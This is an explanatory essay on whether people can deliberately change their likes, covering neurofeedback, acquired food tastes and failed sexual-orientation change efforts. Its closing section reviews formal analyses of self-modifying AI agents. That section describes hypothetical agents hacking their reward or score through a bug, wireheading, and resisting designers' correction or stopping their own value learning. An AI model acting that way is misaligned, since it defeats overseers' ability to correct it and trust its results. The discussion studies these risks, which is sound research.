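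These single-person case studies are reasonable evidence that thought and attention can produce strong pleasure without an outside reward, but they don't show how many people could learn to do this or how long it would take. The nucleus accumbens is involved in wanting as well as pleasure, so the evidence for pleasure is mainly what the meditators reported.

The joy is not connected to anything the meditator used to dislike. Hagerty describes awareness of the outside world dimming as absorption deepens. If Ruth reached that state at the dinner table, she would probably stop noticing the olive. By Byrnes's account of credit assignment, her joy would then not increase her liking for it.

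### Learning from a reading of one's own brain

Brain feedback, or neurofeedback, gives people information about their own brains that they can't get by introspection. A scanner measures activity in a chosen region, and a computer turns the measurement into a simple display. The person tries different thoughts, sees which ones change the display, and repeats those. The scanner tracks changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind brain activity, so people have to learn to read a delayed signal.

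*Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (2022) draws on an experiment in which participants watched a smiley face that rose and fell with activity in the dopamine region of the midbrain. At the cue "Happy Time!", they imagined rewards such as good food, an achievement or time with friends. At the cue "Rest", they did something neutral, such as mental arithmetic. A control group had the same instructions, but their smiley moved in the opposite direction to the activity, so they couldn't learn from it which thoughts raised the activity.

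In *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (2016), Jeff MacInnes, Kathryn Dickerson and colleagues had reported training people to activate part of the same region, the ventral tegmental area. Participants first tried to motivate themselves with any thoughts and images they liked, but this did not consistently activate the region. After training with feedback, they could activate it even when the display was off, so the gain in control outlasted the feedback by at least a few minutes. Comparison groups, including one that received false feedback, did not acquire the same ability. The need for accurate feedback suggests that people are poor judges of which thoughts engage their own dopamine system.

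However, succeeding at the task can be rewarding too. *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* (2019) found that activity in the striatum was higher when the display showed people that they were doing better. Someone whose reward system becomes more active while she watches a rising smiley may therefore be enjoying her success at the task. The test without a display in *Cognitive Neurostimulation* partly addresses this problem, because participants had no feedback showing success to react to.

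The same concern applies to *Upregulation of reward mesolimbic activity and immune response to vaccination* (Lubianiker, Koren, Djerasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people who raise their own reward activity respond better to a hepatitis B vaccine. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, the researchers randomly assigned 85 healthy adults to train with feedback from the reward system (34 people), receive control feedback (34) or receive no feedback (17). Both feedback groups increased their reward activity, even though the control-feedback group wasn't training it.

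The more participants raised activity in the ventral tegmental area, the more their antibodies tended to increase after the vaccine. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in that activity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in antibody response. People who kept the activity high tended to use thoughts involving positive expectations. Nature Asia's *Brain training may help boost the immune system* (2026) suggests from these results that positive thinking might help the brain support immunity.

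But antibody levels did not differ between the three groups. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, that comparison is the best test of whether the training itself had an effect. The correlation could arise because healthier or more optimistic people are better at raising this activity and also respond better to vaccines. Lubianiker and colleagues show that people can change activity in their reward system by thinking, but it remains uncertain whether doing so changes anything in the body.

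It is also unclear how much pleasure such training produces. A person who learned to activate her ventral tegmental area might feel more driven to eat without finding the food any tastier, like the rats whose dopamine system researchers stimulated.

### Making a particular face more likeable

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States* (2016), Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues used feedback to change how much people liked particular things.

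1. Participants rated how much they liked many faces while a scanner recorded activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain.
2. A computer program learned to tell which patterns of activity went with high ratings and which went with low ones.
3. Participants then looked at faces they had rated as neutral and tried to enlarge a disc on the screen by any mental effort they liked. For one group, the disc grew when the pattern in their cingulate cortex resembled the pattern for liked faces. For another, it grew when the pattern resembled the one for disliked faces.
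4. Afterwards, participants rated the faces again.

The first group came to like the neutral faces more, and the second came to like them less. The participants didn't know what the disc measured, so they could hardly have changed their ratings to please the experimenters. The same region could move liking in either direction, so the result depended on the pattern of activity in the region and not just on how active it was.

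This experiment comes closer than any other in this group to attaching liking to a chosen object, but the experimenters chose the object. The participants deliberately enlarged a disc, and their liking for faces then changed without their knowledge. Shibata and colleagues could show that the effect was genuine partly because the participants weren't trying to produce it, so the experiment can't show what people achieve when they do try.

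Ruth could in principle volunteer for a version with olives, knowing and endorsing its purpose. This would be an elaborate form of indirect control. The program would need to learn her brain's pattern for tastes she enjoys, and she would have to produce that pattern while thinking about olives or eating them. She would also start from a strong dislike, whereas the faces were neutral. Even if the training worked, it might change only how she rates a picture of an olive, since Shibata's participants rated faces they saw, and taste reaches the brain by a different route.

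### Mice that raise their own dopamine

Conrad Foo and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward* (2021) that animals can also learn to change reward-related activity. They measured dopamine in the cortex of mice using sensors that lit up in its presence. Untrained mice had spontaneous bursts of dopamine about once every 100 seconds. The experimenters then gave the mice a reward whenever their dopamine rose enough. By the second daily one-hour session, the mice produced larger and more frequent bursts, and they learned to produce them before the reward came. These changes reversed when the experimenters stopped giving the reward.

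The mice had no smiley or disc to watch, so they could tell they had succeeded only by getting the reward. Nobody knows what they were doing mentally. They might have recalled past rewards, or found a posture or movement that reliably preceded a burst. In any case, they were raising dopamine to get an ordinary reward, much as Balleine's rats pressed a lever to get one. If the bursts had been strongly rewarding in themselves, one might have expected the mice to keep producing them after the reward stopped.

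Foo's experiment is evidence against the view that dopamine activity is wholly beyond an animal's control. It fits Byrnes's expectations that a learning brain will search for ways to influence its own reward system and that evolution limits the benefits. The mice gained control over a dopamine signal and used it to obtain an external reward. The experimenters didn't test whether the mice came to like anything more.

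### Attaching the pleasure to the olive

Suppose Ruth spent years learning to bring on joy by meditating. She would have a source of pleasure that didn't depend on food, but she would still dislike olives. To connect the joy to olives, she would have to feel it while focusing mainly on an olive, and the olive's bitterness would compete for her attention.

If she managed it, the update rule would raise the learned value of olives, because an olive's −4 plus the joy's +6 gives +2, the same total as the good dinners in the earlier example. The effect would be just as fragile and would start to fade the first evening she was too tired to meditate. Her brain might also credit the joy to meditating, which had already produced it many times without olives.

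Researchers could test this with people who have already learned to raise activity in the ventral tegmental area. Each participant would taste a food they dislike. Half would raise the activity while tasting it, and the other half a few minutes later. Both groups would have the same training, exposure to the food and amount of self-produced activity. If only the first group enjoyed the food more a week later, when asked just to eat it, the timing of the mental effort would be the likely cause.

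## Long-term attempts to acquire or lose a liking

Few of the experiments described so far lasted longer than eight weeks, and most began with things that people already liked or felt neutral about. In ordinary life, people spend years eating foods they first found nasty, and many come to enjoy them. People have also spent years trying to change which sex they are attracted to, often with far stronger reasons than Ruth has, but very few report that their attractions changed.

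### Learning to enjoy chilli

People dislike the burn of chilli at first. The American psychologist Paul Rozin considers this dislike innate, yet chilli is the most widely eaten spice in the world. In a Mexican village where he worked, almost everyone over the age of five or six liked the burn. The village animals ate chilli every day in discarded leftovers, but none of them preferred it. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010), which quotes these observations, reports that Rozin then tested two tame chimpanzees, and that they did acquire a taste for spicy food.

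The village animals show that eating something daily isn't always enough to make an animal like it. The chimpanzees differed from the village animals in both intelligence and close contact with people, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, concluded that people can acquire the preference simply by eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chilli. People who like chilli still feel the burn that puts others off, but they have come to enjoy it.

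The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* notes that people who eat chilli repeatedly may become less sensitive to it. That could explain why they tolerate it, but not why they seek it out. Rozin also found that people most like the pepper just below the one they can't bear, according to a teaching video from the textbook publisher Macmillan. If they only tolerated the burn, they should prefer a milder pepper.

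Rozin compares eating chilli to riding a roller coaster. The body reacts as if in danger, but the person knows that she is safe, and the combination is thrilling. If he is right, the enjoyment depends partly on thought, because a person who believed that the burn was injuring her wouldn't enjoy it. This probably won't help Ruth like olives, because she already knows that they are harmless and they don't easily produce a thrill.

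The children in the village weren't trying to change their tastes. In WGBH's *How Do We Grow to Like the Foods We Once Hated* (2015), Rozin attributes people's liking for chilli largely to how much others have pressed or taught them to eat it. Families who serve chilli every day both pressure children to eat it and have them taste it repeatedly, so we can't tell from observing them how much each contributes to the liking.

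### Tasting disliked vegetables

Experiments can separate these influences, but few researchers have tried to make adults like a food they dislike. Lissa Davis, Elizabeth Kielb and colleagues (2024) tried this with sweets in *A method to “gamify” exposure to vegetable flavor*. They recruited young adults who ate few vegetables, disliked kale or broccoli, and also disliked asparagus or spinach. For two weeks, 18 of them played a daily game in which they ate six gummies and tried to identify flavours such as kale and broccoli. Another 16 played with flavours such as chicken and oats. Players concentrated on naming the flavour, which avoids Elster's problem of trying too hard to enjoy it.

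All participants tasted real chopped vegetables before the game and after each week, and rated them on a scale where −50 meant "dislike" and 0 meant "neutral". Among those who played with vegetable gummies, the average rating for kale rose from −28 to −8, while the average for broccoli went from 8 to 6. In the other group, the average rating for kale fell from −13 to −22, a change that could easily be due to chance.

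This is the closest thing to an experiment on Ruth, and its result is modest. People went from mildly disliking kale to feeling roughly neutral about it. The two groups' ratings of kale did not differ reliably at any single visit, and ratings of puréed kale did not reliably improve among people who had played the game with vegetable gummies. Nobody tested whether the change lasted after the game ended.

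The gummies were also about two-thirds sugar and corn syrup, which may explain much of the improvement. Capaldi and Privitera (2008), in *Decreasing dislike for sour and bitter in children and adults*, had undergraduates eat broccoli and cauliflower either plain or dipped in sugar water. After five tastings, the students found the vegetables they had eaten with sugar more pleasant, even without the sugar. They did not come to like the vegetables they had eaten plain any better. In a companion experiment, young children drank sweetened grapefruit juice over twenty days. They then liked the unsweetened juice more than before, and still did weeks later.

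Ruth might therefore come to like olives more by eating them with honey for a while than by eating them plain. The grapefruit result goes beyond what the simple learning rule predicts. Under that rule, a sweetened food gains learned value from the sugar and starts to lose it once the sugar is gone. If the children's liking for plain juice persisted for weeks, the taste itself may have become more rewarding.

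Starting out with a dislike may even help people acquire a liking. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingham and colleagues in which women tasted spinach weekly. Liking rose mainly among those who had disliked it, while women who began neutral stayed neutral. Part of that pattern could be statistical, because someone who gives spinach an unusually low rating one day will tend to rate it higher the next time, even if her taste hasn't changed. To rule this out, researchers need a comparison group of people who dislike spinach equally and don't eat it.

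Repetition can also weaken the unpleasant sensation. In Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Relationships Among Unpalatable Oral Stimuli, Saliva, Repeated Exposure, and Sensory Acceptance*, adults who repeatedly drank a bitter "tea" came to find it less bitter. If olives came to taste less bitter to Ruth, she might mind them less without having learned to enjoy bitterness the way chilli eaters enjoy the burn.

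### Diets low in salt or sugar

Adding salt to soup usually makes it more pleasant up to a point, and then less pleasant. Researchers have tested whether a change of diet moves that point. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), Bertino, Beauchamp and colleagues put young adults on low-salt diets and compared them with people who ate as much salt as they liked. *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), by a second group, followed adults for a year.

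Researchers later tried the same with sweetness. *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (Wise, Nattress and colleagues, 2016) compared 13 people who completed a low-sugar diet with 16 who ate normally. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Cad, Mars and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 180 adults to eat few sweet foods, a normal amount or many.

| Study | Diet | Most pleasant level afterwards |
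|---|---|---|
| Bertino and colleagues | 30–50% less sodium, for five months | Less salt in soup and crackers; no change in the comparison group |
| *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* | Low sodium, for up to a year | Salt added to soup fell from 0.72% to 0.33% by week 24 |
| Wise and colleagues | 40% of calories from simple sugars replaced, for three months | 32% sugar in pudding, against 31% in the comparison group |
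| Cad and colleagues (low-sweetness group) | About 30% fewer calories from sweet foods, for six months | No change in liking across six sweet foods |

The salt results are some of the best evidence that adults' pleasure in a taste can change. Participants rated real food as they ate it, and in the year-long study they came to like weakly salted soup more and heavily salted soup less. The change was slow. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010), people strongly dislike less salty food at first, and Bertino's very small group of participants took two to three months to prefer it. The Institute also describes the Arctic explorer Stefansson, who craved salt when he first lived with Inuit groups that didn't use it but found salted food unpalatable within months.

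These people were trying to eat less salt, and enjoying it was not part of their task. One programme did try to gradually retrain the taste of people with high blood pressure. According to NutritionInsight's *Taste buds can adapt to a low salt diet, researchers discover*, their enjoyment of a low-salt diet rose from 4.8 to 6.5 out of 10, but they still preferred salty food. Deliberate training hasn't obviously worked better than changing what people eat.

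Liking for sugar was harder to change. After three months, Wise's low-sugar group found puddings about 40% sweeter than the comparison group did, but their favourite pudding contained just as much sugar. They evidently enjoyed a more intense sweetness than before, since people who preferred a fixed level of perceived sweetness should have wanted less sugar. When they could eat what they liked again, they soon returned to their old sugar intake. NutritionInsight's *Low sugar diet does not change preferred level of sweetness* notes that PepsiCo helped to fund the study and that two of its authors worked for the company.

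A study of 29 people could easily miss a small change, but the larger trial found none either. Cad and colleagues told participants the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its real purpose. Participants tasted six foods, each at five levels of sweetness. Their liking stayed stable throughout the diet and for four months afterwards, by which time they were eating as many sweet foods as before. The diets differed less than planned, so a stricter diet might still have an effect.

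It's also unlikely that people on a low-salt diet reported liking less salt just to please the researchers. People on a low-sugar diet could guess what the researchers hoped for just as easily, but they didn't report liking less sugar.

How long a change in salt preference lasts is unsettled, but it probably depends on whether the person continues the diet. The Institute of Medicine reports that people who eat more salt come to prefer more, and thinks the taste of the food, rather than the amount of salt in the body, causes these shifts. Ruth should probably keep her salt intake as it is, because cured olives are very salty and a low-salt diet might make them taste worse.

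### Attempts to change sexual orientation

Being attracted to one's own sex is not a disorder, and the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders in 1973. People have tried to change their orientation mostly because their religion, family or society disapproved of it. Their attempts are relevant to Ruth's question because many of these people badly wanted to change and tried for years.

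In 2009, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed research since 1960 on efforts to change sexual orientation. It found few rigorous studies and concluded that lasting change is uncommon and that efforts to produce it are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm. In some of the older studies, therapists paired sexual images with electric shocks or drugs that caused nausea. Some men became less aroused by sexual images of every kind, but the studies did not show that they became more attracted to women. By contrast, a single bout of nausea can make a favourite food taste disgusting.

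Supporters of change therapy most often cited a study by the American psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had helped to get homosexuality removed from the American manual of mental disorders. In 2003 he published telephone interviews with 200 people who said their orientation had shifted for at least five years. Most described going from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual. But Spitzer had accepted only people who reported some change, and many of them came through religious ministries and therapists who promoted such change. He also relied on their memories of how they had felt before therapy. In 2012 he retracted his conclusions because he could not judge whether the reports were credible, and he apologised to gay people.

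Even if every account had been accurate, the study couldn't have shown how often such efforts work, because it included only people who reported success.

Dehlin, Galliher and colleagues (2015), in *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Among Current or Former LDS Church Members*, surveyed a broader group of 1,612 current or former members of the LDS, or Mormon, church online. The church teaches that acting on same-sex attraction is a sin, but having it is not. At least 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change their orientation, usually by several methods and for many years. They used religious methods such as prayer, fasting and temple worship more often than therapy. The Salt Lake Tribune quotes Dehlin as saying that no participant had eliminated same-sex attraction.

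In *Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Through Psychotherapy for LGBQ Individuals*, Bradshaw, Dehlin and colleagues looked at respondents to the same survey who had been in therapy. Fewer than 4% reported any change in their core same-sex attraction. Of those whose therapy had aimed at change, 42% said the therapy was not at all effective and 37% said it did moderate to severe harm.

Other respondents rated therapy more highly. Of those who had tried to change through psychiatry, 48% rated it moderately to highly effective, as did 44% of those who had tried psychotherapy, although hardly any had become less attracted to their own sex. They may have been rating something else, such as relief from depression or coming to accept themselves. Bradshaw and Dehlin, in *Survey Says*, add that where people did report a change, it was often in the label they used for themselves or how they lived with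 their attractions. For example, a man may stop calling himself gay and marry a woman while his attractions stay the same.

Evidence of harm has grown since then. Studies found poorer mental health among young people (Ryan and colleagues, 2020), adults (Blosnich and colleagues, 2020), and middle-aged and older people (Meanley and colleagues, 2020) who had been through such efforts. Such surveys can't fully separate the effects of the efforts from those of growing up in a disapproving family, or from distress that led people to seek change. But many people blame the efforts themselves. According to a summary by Dehlin, respondents described the religious methods as the most damaging.

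### Who answers a survey

The Mormon survey has the opposite weakness to Spitzer's study, because people chose whether to take part, and someone who believed that he had become heterosexual might see no reason to answer a survey about being gay. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, research on marriages between a gay and a straight partner has a similar gap, because couples whose marriages work often stay silent.

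Suppose that 4 of every 100 respondents report some change in attraction, but that people whose attractions changed were only a fifth as likely to respond as people whose attractions did not. The 4 would then represent 20 people, alongside 96 who did not change. Even with such a large bias, the true share would be only 20 out of 116, or about 17%. Change would be the usual result only if people whose attractions changed were less than one twenty-fourth as likely to respond.

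The survey also relied on people's memories, and many were looking back over decades. The men recalled realising that they were attracted to their own sex at about 13 on average, and the women at about 16, according to slides from Mormon Stories (2016). People who have left a church may remember their efforts as more hopeless than they seemed at the time, and people who have stayed may remember more progress. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure attraction before and during the efforts, as Bertino and colleagues did with salt, and again afterwards. But recruiting people for a treatment that probably doesn't work and may harm them would be unethical.

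### Why the results differ

Whether a response is innate doesn't predict whether it can change later. People come to enjoy the burn of chilli, which they innately dislike, but their innate liking for sweetness seems to stay about the same however much sweet food they eat.

Timing may matter more. The Institute of Medicine describes evidence that a severe loss of sodium before birth or in infancy can increase a person's liking for salt, perhaps permanently, whereas similar losses in adulthood seem to have no comparable effect. If sexual orientation is also settled early, perhaps before birth, efforts to change it that begin in adolescence come too late. This is speculative, because researchers don't fully understand what determines orientation. Timing would also explain only why adults fail. The salt diets show that adults' preferences can shift in some respects even when early experience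 has a lasting influence.

Repeated contact explains part of the contrast. Everyone who came to like chilli or less salty soup had eaten it many times, while a person who prays to feel differently gets no new experience of what he hopes to enjoy. Byrnes's theory predicts that such wishes will have little effect, because they give the innate circuits it describes nothing to respond to. But some gay church members did have repeated contact, because the church, according to the Tribune, offered them two options, celibacy or marriage to someone of the other sex. If contact were enough, these marriages should regularly have produced attraction, and the few changes people reported suggest that they didn't. The village animals also ate chilli daily without coming to prefer it.

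Rozin's emphasis on social pressure might explain the animal results, but it makes the failure to change sexual orientation more puzzling. A Mormon who became heterosexual could expect the approval of parents, friends and church leaders, and could marry without conflict. That is more social reward than most people get for acquiring a taste. The prospect of it evidently got people to pray, enter therapy and marry, but their attractions mostly stayed the same. By the same reasoning, Ruth's in-laws can probably get her to eat olives more easily than they can make her enjoy them.

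The two kinds of change also differ in size. Kale went from mildly unpleasant to neutral, and people on low-salt diets still liked salt but wanted less of it. People in the Mormon survey hoped to lose a strong attraction to one sex and gain one to the other. No diet study tested a comparable change. The closest was the attempt to weaken adults' liking for sweetness, which also failed.

Success in changing a liking does not seem to depend on trying. Village children learned to like chilli, and gummy players came to like kale more, without trying to. The people who tried to change their orientation failed, although they had a sincere second-order desire and acted on it for years. Ruth is more likely to succeed than they were, mainly because people often come to like bitter foods. Her wish to like olives can help by getting her to keep tasting them.

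## Formal analyses of agents that can change their own goals

Ruth already wants to enjoy olives but finds it hard to make herself enjoy them. An AI that could edit its own code might not have this difficulty. If it disliked a task, it could rewrite whatever made the task unpleasant and enjoy it a second later. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants when it considers the change, and several computer scientists have studied that question mathematically.

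Formal analyses of agents that can change their own goals start from an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro published in 2008. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self has the same goal, so Omohundro expected any sufficiently intelligent system to protect its goals from change, which researchers call goal preservation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into theorems and found agents for which it fails.

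### Painting or accounting

In their model, an agent's goals take the form of a utility function, which gives the course of events so far a score between 0 and 1 at each step. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It picks whatever gives the highest total score, with later steps counting for less. Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it will have at the next step, and so on. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the course of events up to each step, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later scores. The agent could calculate the total by its present goals or by its future ones:

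present goals: u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

future goals: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges future outcomes by the goals it will have then. A realistic agent judges them by its present goals, and correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever goals it has by then. An ignorant agent also uses its present goals, but assumes it will keep acting as planned however it modifies itself.

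Suppose an agent values a day of painting at 10 and a day of accounting at 2. It could change itself to value painting at 2 and accounting at 20, and would then spend its days on accounts. (The numbers are invented, and dividing them all by 20 would fit them to the 0-to-1 scale.)

| Agent | What it expects to do after the change | Score per day if it stays the same | Score per day if it changes |
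|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Accounting, which it will value at 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Ignorant | Painting, which it values at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Accounting, which it values at 2 | 10 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent becomes an accountant, the realistic agent goes on painting, and the ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent free to choose its goals can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, its total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, the most any agent could get. They imagine a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own score permanently to 1, so it no longer needs to win at chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and could be hard to stop.

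An ignorant agent gives the same score to every change it could make to itself, so it might seriously damage itself without any motive. A Mars rover, for example, could drive into a rock and wreck its computer.

The realistic agent preserves its goals. If it starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, any later version it creates will also choose the best actions by that function, at least in the situations it actually encounters. It can still rewrite itself to run faster. It would leave the bug in the chess interface alone, because a version of itself that scored every position at 1 would win fewer games.

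The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do. It also assumes that a change inside the agent can't by itself affect what the agent perceives or how its original utility function scores events.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent in his model will never change itself if it does so only when the change would serve its present goals strictly better. Everitt and colleagues later showed a broader result, that their agent makes only harmless changes even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

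Goal preservation also has disadvantages. If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they built it to learn better values gradually, it might modify itself to stop learning.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the painter turns itself into an accountant at noon. It pursued painting while it valued painting and accounting while it valued accounting, so it never neglected a goal it had at the time. An agent that cared only about the present moment would lose nothing by changing. But if the agent's goal at noon includes painting in the afternoon, the change is a very poor way to achieve it. The realistic agent has this kind of goal, because it adds up scores for all future steps.

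### When present goals favour a change

An agent that judges a change to its goals by its present goals doesn't always reject the change. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes writes that he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. His present goals can explain both reactions, because which ice cream he eats makes little difference to anything he cares about, whereas he would probably look after his children less well if he stopped loving them.

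Ruth's dislike of olives gets in the way of things she values. Suppose that at each dinner, sharing the olives is worth +5 to her and their bitterness is worth −4, so eating them comes to +1. On half the evenings she is too tired to ignore the bitterness and hides the olives instead, which scores 0, so her average is +0.5. Without the dislike, she would eat the olives every evening, and her average would rise to +1 even if she still counted the bitterness at −4. If she instead minds only the unpleasant feeling that the bitterness gives her, that feeling would disappear with the dislike, and each dinner would be worth +5.

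The realistic agent in the theorem couldn't gain in either of these ways. It never gets tired, so it would eat the olives every evening for +1 without needing to change. It also couldn't escape an unpleasant feeling by changing itself, because the model assumes that such changes don't affect what the agent perceives. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a rational person would keep all her dislikes.

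Hibbard's proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program, so it excludes another possible benefit of changing goals, which is that others may respond to the change. If the neighbour of Hume's farmer could see whether the farmer wanted to repay help, acquiring that desire would serve the farmer's present goals. Ruth has a similar reason to change what she likes if her in-laws can tell real enjoyment from politeness.

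### Valuing the law and valuing that value

The agents in these theorems evaluate their own goals only by what those goals lead to. People also have opinions about the goals themselves, and Byrnes expects that a brain-like agent could too. In *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, he imagines designers who want an AI to obey the law. The AI might or might not find plans that involve obeying the law appealing, and it might also like or dislike the thought "I value obeying the law".

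Suppose an AI agent values obeying the law but doesn't value having that value. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, it has a desire it would rather not have. It might hack into its code to remove the desire. Even if the code were perfectly secure, an idea Byrnes treats as a joke, the agent could probably still steer its credit assignment by choosing what to think about and when. Its designers would want to prevent that.

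Now suppose the AI doesn't care about the law but wishes it did. It is in Ruth's position, and its designers would want it to succeed in changing. But an AI could use the same methods to get rid of good values or bad ones, so a safeguard that stopped AIs from steering their own learning would preserve both.

Byrnes thinks an AI that wants to obey the law, but starts with no opinion about that desire, is very likely to end up endorsing it. The AI can work out that it will obey the law if it keeps wanting to. It already likes that outcome, so it comes to like the desire that leads to it. Much the same reasoning leads the realistic agent to preserve its goals.

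People nevertheless often wish they had different desires. Byrnes thinks that such wishes almost always involve pride or shame about how others see us. In a discussion of his 2025 post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says that the underlying drive for approval is very weak in sociopaths. If he is right, sociopaths should seldom have such wishes, and psychologists could test that prediction.

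But Ruth's wish doesn't depend entirely on approval. She believes olives are good for her, so she might want to like them even if nobody saw her eat one. A dislike can obstruct a goal unrelated to other people's opinions. An AI with several separate drives could have the same problem, even if its designers gave it no desire for approval.

Goal preservation is also a problem for designers who use reward to teach an AI its values. A brain-like agent's learned values start out random, and credit assignment has to keep changing them until they are good. But once the agent has goals of its own, it has a reason to stop this process. Byrnes thinks designers would have to rely on the agent being too incompetent to interfere at first, and then on its endorsing the process by the time it could interfere, a handoff he calls "terrifying".

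### Wireheading

Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire in what researchers took to be the brain's pleasure centres.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish wireheading from changing goals. If the chess-playing AI sets its utility function to 1, it has changed its goal. If it wireheads by altering the chess program to report a win after every move, it still has the goal of getting reward and has found an easier way to achieve it. Their theorem doesn't rule out wireheading, even for a realistic agent, because wireheading serves the present goal of an agent that seeks reward.

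Hibbard suggests avoiding the problem by making the agent's goals depend on its model of the world instead of directly on what it observes. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, so he doesn't want to be deceived about how they are.

Hibbard also works through a case in which an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the position of a switch. The switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. By watching it, the agent can be right on three steps out of four, and it guesses correctly on half of the rest. Its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it would have to guess at every step and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. Hibbard shows this for two small examples and doesn't prove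 it for agents in general.

Byrnes asks whether a brain-like agent would learn to want reward for its own sake. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead (wanting more reward, all else being equal) from a strong one (wanting nothing else). If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost no one has the strong one.

He gives several reasons why even the weak drive might not develop. An agent can't want reward until it has a concept of reward, and by then it may already have credited the reward to other ideas. For example, a child learns that sweets are rewarding long before she learns that her brain has reward signals, so the credit stays with the sweets (the "finders keepers" effect). Credit may also go mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, which would favour the sight of the sweets over the reward itself. And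 the brain may tend to credit simple sights and sounds before abstract ideas.

These reasons don't rule out wireheading. An agent will sometimes be thinking about its reward when an unexpected reward arrives, which can give the idea of reward some appeal. But things like food and friendship will have gained appeal too, so Byrnes expects the desire for reward to compete with other desires. The hedonistic agent in the theorem has no other desires that could compete with getting a higher score.

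Designers can't stop an agent from hacking its reward signal by making its learned values more accurate. An agent that predicted reward perfectly would see that hacking the signal would bring an enormous amount of reward, and would do so. An agent that saw little appeal in hacking would be underestimating the reward, and Byrnes would much prefer that it kept making this mistake.

### Whose preferences should count

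The painter should go on painting according to its present goals, but become an accountant according to its future ones. To choose fairly, we would need a standard that doesn't already favour one set of goals. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) look for such a standard in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which covers a related situation where an AI can influence a person's preferences. Their model has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could reach. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to all of these functions.

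In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who currently never wants to see them but would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the AI tries to maximise Bob's total satisfaction over time, judging each moment by what he wants then. Showing him the first theory loses 100 points because he still hates it, but it converts him, so each later theory gains 100 points. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

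An AI that followed Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone. But if it first met him after he had been converted into a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing in conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable, so it is less obvious than it first seems that the original Bob should decide. The numbers could equally represent a boy who hates piano lessons and grows into a man who loves the piano. We trust the pianist and distrust the conspiracy theorist because of what we think about pianos and conspiracies, which the mathematics does not represent.

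Following someone's present preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it, scored at −10 points per step. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The realistic agent avoids this problem because it chooses its actions and future goals separately, whereas Derek can't become a poet without acquiring a poet's feelings about it.

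Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for an AI to choose which of a person's preferences to count, such as using the person's final preferences or those they would have had without the AI. Each either encourages influence that the person may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. One of their own proposals allows the AI to act only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing.

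By that standard, the painter shouldn't become an accountant. It opposes the change by 10 to 2, although the accountant it would become prefers the change by 20 to 2. Ruth has a better case for changing, because she already wants to enjoy olives and would presumably be glad of the change afterwards. Her case would become ambiguous if she might instead end up despising herself for giving in to her in-laws.

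### Real brains and current AI

The formal agents differ from people not only in their freedom to change but also in having one utility function that scores every course of events consistently. Byrnes expects human desires to be somewhat inconsistent, because credit assignment adjusts them piece by piece, using simple rules. Coming to like olives may also seem well worth the trouble when Ruth is thinking about her family, but much less so when she is thinking about the taste. She therefore has no single set of present goals by which to judge the change.

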